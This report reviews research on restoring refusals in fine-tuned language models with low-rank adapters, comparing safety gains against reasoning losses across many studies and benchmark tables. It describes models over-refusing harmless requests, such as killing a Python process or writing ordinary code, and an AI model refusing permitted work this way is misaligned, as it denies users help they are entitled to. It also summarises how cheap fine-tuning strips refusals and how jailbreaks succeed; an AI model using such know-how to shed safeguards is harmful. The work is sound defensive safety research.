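# Low-rank adapters for restoring refusals in language models: safety gained and capability lost

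## What is safety repair, and what does a low-rank adapter restrict?

Safety repair is further training to make a language model refuse harmful requests again after it has stopped doing so. Refusals often weaken unintentionally when companies or individual developers fine-tune a released chat model, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for a purpose such as writing code. Restoring the refusals can damage other abilities, and researchers call damage to reasoning the safety tax. A low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) limits how training may change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The hope is that such a limited change can restore the refusals while preserving most of the model's other abilities.

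### How developers train refusals in

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a written refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusal token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a request x and a target answer y, training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the target. Nothing in this formula mentions harm. The model only learns that requests of a certain kind precede answers such as "I can't help with that", and it has to pick up from the examples which kind that is.

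Teaching a model to refuse harmful prompts takes few examples. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,000 harmful prompts and their refusals into 20,000 ordinary instructions. After training on this mixture, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and a model of 1.5 billion resisted about 75%. Developers of larger systems use similar or lower proportions. For example, the training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has 4,000 safety examples alongside 822,000 conversations about the use of software tools.

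Many developers add a preference-training stage. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is the safe one. For a harmless prompt, the better answer is the helpful one and the worse answer is a needless refusal. A second model learns from these pairs to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals on three models and found that the method, as well as the data, changes how a model computes a refusal. None of the methods spread refusals over many components while also preserving general ability and leaving the refusals correctable by small edits.

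OpenAI has partly moved away from having models either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this binary choice works poorly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses, since a high-level answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. Work on safety repair has mostly used plain refusals, which are easier to train and count.

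### How later fine-tuning weakens them

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Refusals also fell, though by less, after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless everyday instructions.

The most thorough measurement of this second effect comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers used LoRA to train seven chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters separately on each of five harmless datasets, with 1,600 examples per run. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples, and so produced 105 fine-tuned models.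 They then gave each model 288 harmful requests, and another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. Partial help counted as compliance, even with disclaimers.

A run counted as weakening refusal if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its runs, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. School mathematics (the GSM8K dataset) and medical examination questions (MedQA) barely changed refusals, except that GSM8K raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points.

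Cao and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, on two of the models. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over the three seeds.

| Model and training data | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 0.7% | 46.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 0.7% | 45.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Code-Alpaca | 0.7% | 38.9% | 78.7% |
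| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 3.1% | 25.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 3.1% | 28.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Code-Alpaca | 3.1% | 28.4% | 62.1% |

Full fine-tuning did more damage in every row, but the restriction on the weights may not explain all of the difference, because the table compares two common recipes that also differ in other ways. The LoRA runs changed only the attention matrices, which pass information between tokens, and used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times as high.

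Among the LoRA runs, changing only the random seed shifted compliance with harmful requests by up to 26 percentage points. After three runs on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of harmful requests. A ten-point gap between two single runs may therefore be due to chance. Research groups also sometimes disagree about which datasets are safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, while Cao and colleagues found compliance of 0.3% in all three of their runs with that model and dataset. Differences in the training recipe or the test probably explain the discrepancy, but nobody seems to have checked.

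Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusal. The model may forget its earlier training, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. Cao and colleagues tested one form of the first idea. They fitted a probe on each original model, a simple linear classifier that uses the model's internal state to separate harmful from harmless requests, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 of the study's fine-tuned models (the 105 mentioned earlier exclude a further model and the full fine-tunes). At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

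This evidence suggests that the fine-tuned models still encode that a request is harmful, but less of that information reaches the point where the answer starts. This is only mildly encouraging for repair. There may be less to rebuild than an 80% compliance rate suggests, but a probe detects what information is present, not whether the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues did not try to restore refusals.

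### Repair and prevention

Prevention acts before or during task training so that the model keeps its refusals. For example, *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed module that keeps a task adapter's changes away from the internal features the model uses on harmful prompts. Repair, the subject of this report, starts from a model that has already lost its refusals.

Defences are commonly divided into those that act before, during and after fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this division in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and found in their own tests that a defence built for one phase rarely works against attacks from another. *SLDR* (2026) lists several kinds of repair besides further training, including removing weights, rolling back part of the fine-tuning and restoring selected parameters.

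Only those involved in the task training can use prevention, whereas anyone who has the finished weights can attempt a repair. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that methods that keep the weights close to their old values tend to fail for reasoning models, because learning to reason takes longer training and larger weight changes than ordinary instruction tuning. In that case, developers do the safety training after the reasoning training.

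LoRA can be involved in either damaging a model's safety or repairing it. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, training an adapter on an everyday task weakened the model's safety. In a repair, the adapter is trained to restore refusals, and the weights beneath it hold the abilities to be preserved.

### What the adapter can change

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each takes in a list of k numbers, x, and puts out a list of d numbers, Wx. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave W as it is and to train an addition to it:

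W′ = W + (α/r) B A

Here W is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the matrix that the repaired model uses. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and training changes only these two matrices. The rank r is a small whole number that the developer picks before training, and the constant α scales the product BA. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until the first training step. After training, the developer can permanently add the scaled product to W, so the model runs no slower than before.

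The restriction is easiest to see at rank 1, where B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For any input x, the adapter computes the number ax and adds αb times that number to the output. The adapter can therefore only shift the output forwards or backwards along b, and the input determines which way and how far. A rank-8 adapter can combine eight such directions.

The savings are large. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main layers are 4,096 numbers wide and the inner layers of the feed-forward blocks 14,336. A matrix that connects the two has 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or about 58.7 million. An adapter needs r × (d + k) parameters, which gives:

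| What may change | Trainable parameters | Share of the matrix | Independent directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 18,432 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Rank-8 adapter | 147,456 | 0.25% | 8 |
| The whole matrix | 58,720,256 | 100% | up to 4,096 |

A rank-1 adapter over all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines.

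An adapter with few parameters can still change the weights a lot. The product BA usually has a non-zero entry for every one of the 58.7 million weights, so even a rank-1 adapter can shift them all. The rank also doesn't limit how far they shift. Doubling every entry of b doubles the whole change without adding a parameter. The size of the change depends instead on α, the learning rate and the length of training.

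Thinking Machines found that LoRA, with the right settings, fits small and medium-sized datasets as well as full fine-tuning does. A set of about a thousand refusals is small by that standard, so an adapter should have enough capacity to learn them. It also has enough capacity to do harm. One of Cao and colleagues' attention-only, rank-16 adapters raised Ministral-8B's compliance from 24% to 92%. So if repairing a model with an adapter does preserve its other abilities, the small number of parameters cannot be the only reason.

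A mask narrows the update further. It is a matrix M of zeros and ones that multiplies the adapter's change entry by entry, W′ = W + M ⊙ (α/r)BA, so every weight where M is zero keeps its old value. For instance, if a whole row of M is zero, the neuron computed by the same row of W keeps all its incoming weights, while the adapter still changes the weights of other neurons.

### How to score a repair

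The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts with which a model complies according to a judge, so lower is safer. The compliance figures of Cao and colleagues are attack success rates. Some researchers reverse the scale, such as Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who plot a safety score on which higher is better. The judge is nearly always another language model, and the result depends heavily on its instructions. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s in their harmfulness rate, which is a stricter test of harm than one that counts partial help.

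A low attack success rate doesn't show that a model is still useful, since a model that produces only gibberish would score zero. Repaired models are therefore also measured on utility, which is performance on tasks unrelated to refusal, such as knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions. For reasoning models, the common measure of utility is Pass@1. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compute it by sampling eight answers to each question, taking the fraction that are correct, and averaging over the questions.

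A third kind of failure is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, typically those that resemble harmful ones. Utility benchmarks miss it because they seldom contain anything that sounds dangerous. Lu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. After their refusal training, models refused more than 20% of such prompts. Their explanation is that a training step on one prompt changes the answer to another in proportion to the two prompts' similarity, measured by the overlap of their gradients (the weight changes that training on each would produce). By that measure, the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes stayed similar throughout training, so training models to refuse the harmful prompts also made them refuse the harmless ones.

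More refusal examples can make over-refusal worse while barely improving safety. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B trained on 256 bare refusals complied with 3% of the harmful prompts in a standard set, but with only 48% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful ones. With 1,024 refusals, it complied with 1% of the harmful prompts and 24% of the harmless ones. When the training answers gave reasons without the stock refusal, it complied with 2% to 3% of the harmful prompts and more than 70% of the harmless ones at both training sizes. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from the wording of the answers.

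Since a repair has to do well on more than one measure, researchers often compare whole sets of results. They save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training and plot each one's safety against its utility. The Pareto frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both. Take three invented ones:

| Checkpoint | Attack success rate | Mathematics accuracy |
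|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 50% |
| B | 5% | 62% |
| C | 8% | 58% |

C is not on the frontier because B is both safer and more accurate. A and B are both on the frontier because A is safer but less accurate than B. The choice between them depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up for three points of safety. One training method is better than another, in this sense, if its frontier lies further towards low attack success and high accuracy. The plot doesn't measure refusals of harmless questions, so checkpoint A would stay on the frontier even if it refused half of all harmless questions about killing Python processes.

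## What does restoring refusals cost when every weight can change?

Full fine-tuning can restore refusals almost completely, but the reported cost ranges from nothing to about two-thirds of a model's reasoning accuracy. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, coined the term safety tax and reported one of the larger losses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, later gave it a formula:

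T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)),

where J is the average score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ stands for the weights before refusal training and θ for the weights after it. If the score rises, the tax is zero.

### The Safety Tax study

Huang and colleagues studied a simplified version of the two-stage pipeline that DeepSeek described for its reasoning model R1. A developer first trains a chat model to reason at length, which weakens its refusals, and then trains the result on safety data. The researchers skipped the first stage by downloading three reasoning models that had been trained from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. For the second stage, they fully fine-tuned the models on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using five epochs (passes through the data) and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. This took 10 to 15 minutes on eight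 high-end graphics processors.

The harmful score is the attack success rate on 1,000 harmful questions, as judged by a moderation model. The reasoning tests were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table gives the results, in per cent, for s1.1-32B with two safety datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain.

| Model | Harmful score | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average reasoning |
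|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |

Ten minutes of training with DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the original chat model had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points, but the resulting model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model.

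For the other two models, Huang and colleagues reported only GPQA as a measure of reasoning:

| Model | Measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Harmful score | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| | GPQA | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| LIMO-32B | Harmful score | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| | GPQA | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |

DirectRefusal cost both models about 15 points. SafeChain cost LIMO-32B 8 points and made it no safer.

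### What the two datasets teach

Huang and colleagues made DirectRefusal by taking existing refusals and putting the same thought before each one: "I should not answer this question!" The model learns to write this sentence instead of its usual reasoning and then refuse. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's responses, which contain long thoughts that differ from question to question. In one, the model considers why a user might want classified information, what the law says and who could be harmed, and then plans a polite refusal. All the questions in DirectRefusal and in the study's 1,000 SafeChain examples are harmful, so neither set shows the model reasoning toward a helpful answer.

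The researchers illustrated the difference by asking for "the f word" in Spanish. The original s1.1-32B reasoned at length and supplied a swear word. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer, but wrongly decided that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with f. After DirectRefusal training, it refused immediately. Many people would consider the question harmless. If it is, that refusal is an example of over-refusal, which the study didn't measure.

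### Is the data to blame?

Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point. A closely related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, and Huang and colleagues guessed that training on text resembling a model's own output does less damage to its capabilities. However, SafeChain also improved the model's safety only slightly.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, based a method on this guess. They had the model being repaired rewrite the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words, and kept the original if the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or mentioned the rewriting task. They then fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-7B on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets: DirectRefusal; STAR-1, whose reasoning cites written safety policies; and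 R1-ACT, whose reasoning begins with a judgment of whether the request is harmful.

| Training data | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Average reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 57.8% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 99.5% | 18.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 96.3% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1, original | 98.4% | 40.7% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 98.1% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT, original | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 98.4% | 42.3% |

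Training s1.1-32B on the original DirectRefusal lowered its reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%, while training on the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%. Every weight was free to change in all of these runs, so the data clearly matter. But the rewritten sets still lowered the 7B model's score by 9 to 16 points, and rewriting STAR-1 recovered only 3 points.

The reason rewriting helps is less clear. Xie and colleagues blame the gap between the safety data and the model's own outputs. They show that accuracy falls as the trained model's answers to mathematics problems become less similar to the original model's. That correlation is weak evidence, because a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different solutions whatever the cause. Rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's one fixed thought with varied ones, and that variety might explain the benefit.

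Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals rather than lost skill, because a model that refuses a mathematics problem gets no credit for it. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 kept repeating phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They think this repetition explains why the trained models' mathematics answers shared so few words with the original model's.

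### Or the number of weights that move?

Xie and colleagues also tested a low-rank adapter in a side experiment with DirectRefusal. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form, at rank 16. With the rewritten data, s1.1-7B gave 98.7% safe responses and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its score before this training. Full fine-tuning on the same data had given 96.3% and 48.7%. These results favour the adapter, but it was also trained with a learning rate five times lower and for 15 epochs instead of five.

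With the original data, the adapter seemed to learn nothing. The model's scores on all three tests of harmful prompts were identical to the untrained model's, which may mean that something went wrong in the run. In another experiment by Xie and colleagues, full fine-tuning on just ten examples from DirectRefusal reached 89.3% safe responses, so the data is unlikely to be that hard to learn from.

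Unsuitable training data can reduce a model's capability even when only an adapter is trained. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on refusals that each model had written itself. They got these refusals by adding an instruction to refuse, which they left out of the training examples. Qwen3-1.7B lost half a point of reasoning accuracy when trained on its own refusals, but 22.6 points when trained on refusals from a DeepSeek model of similar size.

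Suitable data does not always protect a model when every weight can change. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ThinkSafe method with full fine-tuning. The table compares the two studies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on the average of the three reasoning tests both used (GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA).

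| Model | Study | Weights trained | HarmBench attack success | Average reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Lee and colleagues | Adapter | 68.4% → 40.4% | 56.5% → 55.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fu and colleagues | All | 83.2% → 7.6% | 59.9% → 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Lee and colleagues | Adapter | 35.1% → 9.1% | 76.7% → 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fu and colleagues | All | 35.7% → 0.8% | 83.8% → 82.2% |

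The adapters preserved more reasoning but restored fewer refusals. The starting scores show that the two groups tested differently, so we can't determine the exact size of either effect from the table. Both groups also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, whereas Cao and colleagues used a much higher rate for adapters than for full fine-tuning. The adapters may therefore have preserved reasoning partly because they learned less.

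### Full fine-tuning with little or no loss

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the dataset of that name, found almost no loss of reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning of five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, raised safe responses by 40 points on average and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1 points. The 7B model's reasoning score fell by 3 points, while the 32B model's rose by 1.3.

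Xie and colleagues' model lost 17 points after training on the same 1,000 examples. They used the same learning rate as the Safety Tax study, five times that of Wang and colleagues, and repaired a different model. The data-mismatch explanation also predicts a smaller loss for the models that Wang and colleagues repaired, because those models had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1, which also wrote STAR-1's reasoning. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the data mismatch. Sun and colleagues also trained three of the DeepSeek models on STAR-1 and measured losses of 2.5 to 4.7 points.

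The loss also depends on model size. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3 models on SafeChain, the 0.6B model lost 12.7 points, the 1.7B model lost 5.1 and the 8B model lost none. However, the 8B model's average rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 34% after the training.

Fu and colleagues suggest a cause of the tax besides mismatched data. Supervised fine-tuning counts every token of a fixed example equally, but the choice between refusing and complying depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. They instead have the model write its own answer during training, while a frozen copy given an extra safety instruction supplies the target probabilities for each next token. The weights hardly change where the two already agree. With this method, Qwen3-8B's harmful responses fell from 27.3% to 1.9%, and its average reasoning score rose from 84.0% to 86.6%.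 Qwen3-0.6B's average reasoning score still fell by 3.7 points.

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined where the training signal in this kind of method comes from. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the signal, and most of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. They therefore trained only on the roughly 2% of tokens that were related to safety, and report better safety and reasoning than when training on every token.

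Huang and colleagues had left open whether reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, would also carry a tax. Sun and colleagues found that two standard versions with a single safety reward cost a 7B model between 3 and 4 points. Their own method adds reasoning problems to the training and compares two gradients at each step, gₛ for safety and gᵣ for reasoning. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that points against the reasoning gradient:

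g̃ₛ = gₛ − (min(0, ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩) / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ

For small steps, the corrected update should not reduce performance on the reasoning problems used in training. The average score on general tests rose slightly for the 1.5B and 14B models and fell by 0.7 points for the 7B model. The 7B average includes a larger drop, from 39.8% to 33.7%, on one of its two coding tests. These averages do not measure over-refusal. The 7B model refused 48% of harmless prompts across three tests, compared with 5% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced this to 22%.

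A model can also be repaired without gradients. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used 30 training prompts to repair VibeThinker-3B. At each step they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored the copies' answers, and moved the weights towards the better copies while pulling them back towards their original values. The model became safer and largely kept its accuracy in mathematics, although the same judge model scored answers in both training and testing.

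### What a low-rank repair has to beat

Full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal with the Safety Tax settings is a weak baseline for an adapter, because full fine-tuning can avoid much of the reasoning loss with other data or a lower learning rate. A fair test would use the same model and data for both methods, tune the learning rate separately for each, and compare reasoning at equal rates of attack success and over-refusal.

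How much an adapter could improve on full fine-tuning depends on the model. For Qwen3-8B, Fu and colleagues' best full fine-tuning left almost no harmful responses and no loss of reasoning accuracy, so an adapter could mainly help by reducing refusals of harmless prompts, which remained at 6%, or by lowering the cost of training. After the same treatment, Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful responses to 15% of harmful prompts and lost reasoning accuracy, so a better method could improve it more.

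## Does training only a low-rank adapter restore refusals at a lower cost?

In most published comparisons, training only a low-rank adapter to refuse preserves more of a model's other abilities than training all its weights, but usually leaves the model slightly less safe. Two studies compared the methods directly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman restored refusals in reasoning models that had lost them. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained chat models that could already refuse but often failed to do so when given jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or pressure the model into answering it. Neither study measured over-refusal on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and other experiments suggest that using an adapter does not prevent it.

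### Repairing reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, two built on Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters and one built on Llama with 8 billion. When Lee and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 8-billion models, the models complied with 64% and 54% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained each model in two ways on DirectRefusal, the dataset that produced the largest losses in the Safety Tax study. One run updated every weight for five epochs. The other trained rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers for ten epochs, using half as many GPUs. They tested a checkpoint after every epoch. The safety tests were StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, two collections of plainly worded harmful questions. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP.

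The results, presented mainly as plots, are similar for all three models. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much less accurate. The adapters made them about as safe and kept accuracy close to its original level. The 7B model's best adapter checkpoints scored higher than the unrepaired model on every reasoning test, though they were about three percentage points less safe than the fully fine-tuned model. The 8B model lost a little accuracy on AIME. The 14B model matched the safety of full fine-tuning but lost a little accuracy on the programming tests and, according to an appendix, also had a small gap on AIME.

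The 7B model's gains are probably weak evidence that the adapter improved reasoning. AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The adapter run also produced ten checkpoints, and the best of ten noisy scores tends to exceed the unrepaired model's single score even if the training changed nothing. The contrast with full fine-tuning is much larger than this effect, so it is safer to conclude that the adapter did little harm.

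The adapters beat full fine-tuning when both used the Safety Tax learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but full fine-tuning can probably do better with a lower rate. Shorter training doesn't explain how the adapters preserved reasoning. Judging by the batch sizes in the paper, they took four times as many training steps as full fine-tuning on the 7B and 8B models, and twice as many on the 14B model.

Part of the damage from full fine-tuning seems to be that the models often refuse to write code. The standard test software begins each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script, which pushed these models into writing code anyway and made the reasoning models skip their reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman therefore removed the sentence. They suspect that it also explains some odd results in the study that introduced SafeChain, where a fully fine-tuned model did well at programming and the original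 reasoning model did badly.

Without the sentence, a refusal to write a harmless function counts as a wrong answer, so some of the accuracy lost through full fine-tuning came from over-refusal. A developer could perhaps recover that accuracy more easily than a lost skill, for instance by adding harmless requests to the training data.

### Harmless requests and disguised ones

If the adapter's advantage comes partly from fewer needless refusals, it should do well on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, but the available results are discouraging. Lee and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on DirectRefusal as a baseline for their own method, using some of the same DeepSeek models. The adapters changed two of the attention matrices in each layer and were trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The table gives percentages before and after this training. WildJailbreak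 is a set of jailbreak prompts, and the reasoning score is an average over four tests.

| Model | StrongREJECT, complied | WildJailbreak, complied | XSTest, refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 82.1 → 82.8 | 51.6 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 8.4 | 53.8 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 63.6 → 33.6 | 53.2 → 50.2 | 1.2 → 43.6 | 69.2 → 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 54.0 → 0.6 | 49.7 → 32.6 | 0.4 → 50.0 | 67.7 → 62.9 |
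| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5 → 11.8 | 52.8 → 36.3 | 5.2 → 83.6 | 45.0 → 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 1.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 0.4 → 37.6 | 76.1 → 78.0 |

The 8B DeepSeek model was almost perfectly safe on StrongREJECT, but it still complied with a third of the jailbreaks and refused half of the harmless prompts. Qwen3-0.6B did worse, refusing 84% of the harmless prompts and complying with 36% of the jailbreaks, as if it had learned to react mostly to alarming words. A repair that looks complete on plain harmful requests can therefore still fail on jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Both of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's safety tests use only plain requests, so their plots can't show whether their adapters had the same weaknesses.

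The smallest DeepSeek model's responses to harmful requests hardly changed, and the 7B model recovered only some of its refusals. Xie and colleagues used the same low learning rate and also saw no change in safety after training an adapter on the original DirectRefusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman adapted different layers, using a learning rate five times higher and more epochs, and their 7B model became almost as safe as with full fine-tuning. The small reasoning losses of the 1.5B and 7B models in the table are therefore weak evidence for the adapter.

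It is less clear whether adapters cause more or less over-refusal than full fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues measured it for full fine-tuning of s1.1-7B, which refused no XSTest prompts before training on DirectRefusal and about 50% afterwards, close to the 44% and 50% for the 7B and 8B adapters in the table. When fully fine-tuned on STAR-1 instead, s1.1-7B refused 51%. Lee and colleagues trained an 8B DeepSeek model on STAR-1 through an adapter, and it refused 12% while complying with only 4% of StrongREJECT prompts. But STAR-1 may suit DeepSeek's models better, since DeepSeek's R1 wrote the reasoning in it. Neither group reported XSTest results for the same model trained both ways.

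### Strengthening chat models

Mou and colleagues give fuller numbers, but for the different task of making models resist jailbreaks. They started from the released chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained them on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types from the SafeEdit dataset. GPT-4 wrote the safe answers, and the dataset's makers corrected some by hand.

Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the adapters and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, after finding that models forgot too much when fully fine-tuned at high rates and that adapters learned slowly at low ones. This addresses one objection to Xue and Mirzasoleiman's reasoning-model study, which used a rate 50 times higher for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning on a mixture of the 4,000 jailbreak examples and 12,000 ordinary instructions from the OpenOrca dataset.

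The next table shows the results of refusal training. The WildJailbreak and SALAD-Bench columns give attack success rates in per cent. MT-Bench is a conversation test in which GPT-4o scores answers from 1 to 10, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | SALAD-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 34.46 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
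| | Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 2.06 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, refusals only | 7.80 | 1.24 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 24.62 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 0.02 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 3.22 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, refusals only | 0.45 | 0.24 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
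| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 43.14 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | Full, refusals only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 3.72 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA, refusals only | 7.15 | 1.12 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

On Qwen, full fine-tuning on refusals lowered the MATH-500 score by 10.8 points, or 54 of the 500 problems. The adapter lowered it by one point, or five problems, which could easily be chance. But about one WildJailbreak prompt in thirteen still succeeded with the adapter, compared with one in two thousand after full fine-tuning. Mistral shows a similar gap in safety, while for Llama the gap is under half a point.

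The results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, fall between these cases. Full fine-tuning lowered its WildJailbreak attack success rate from 29.55% to 0.10%, but also lowered its MATH-500 score from 74.8 to 59.4. With an adapter, the attack success rate fell to 6.10% and the MATH-500 score fell to 71.0. This 3.8-point loss is less likely to be noise than the 7B model's one-point loss with an adapter.

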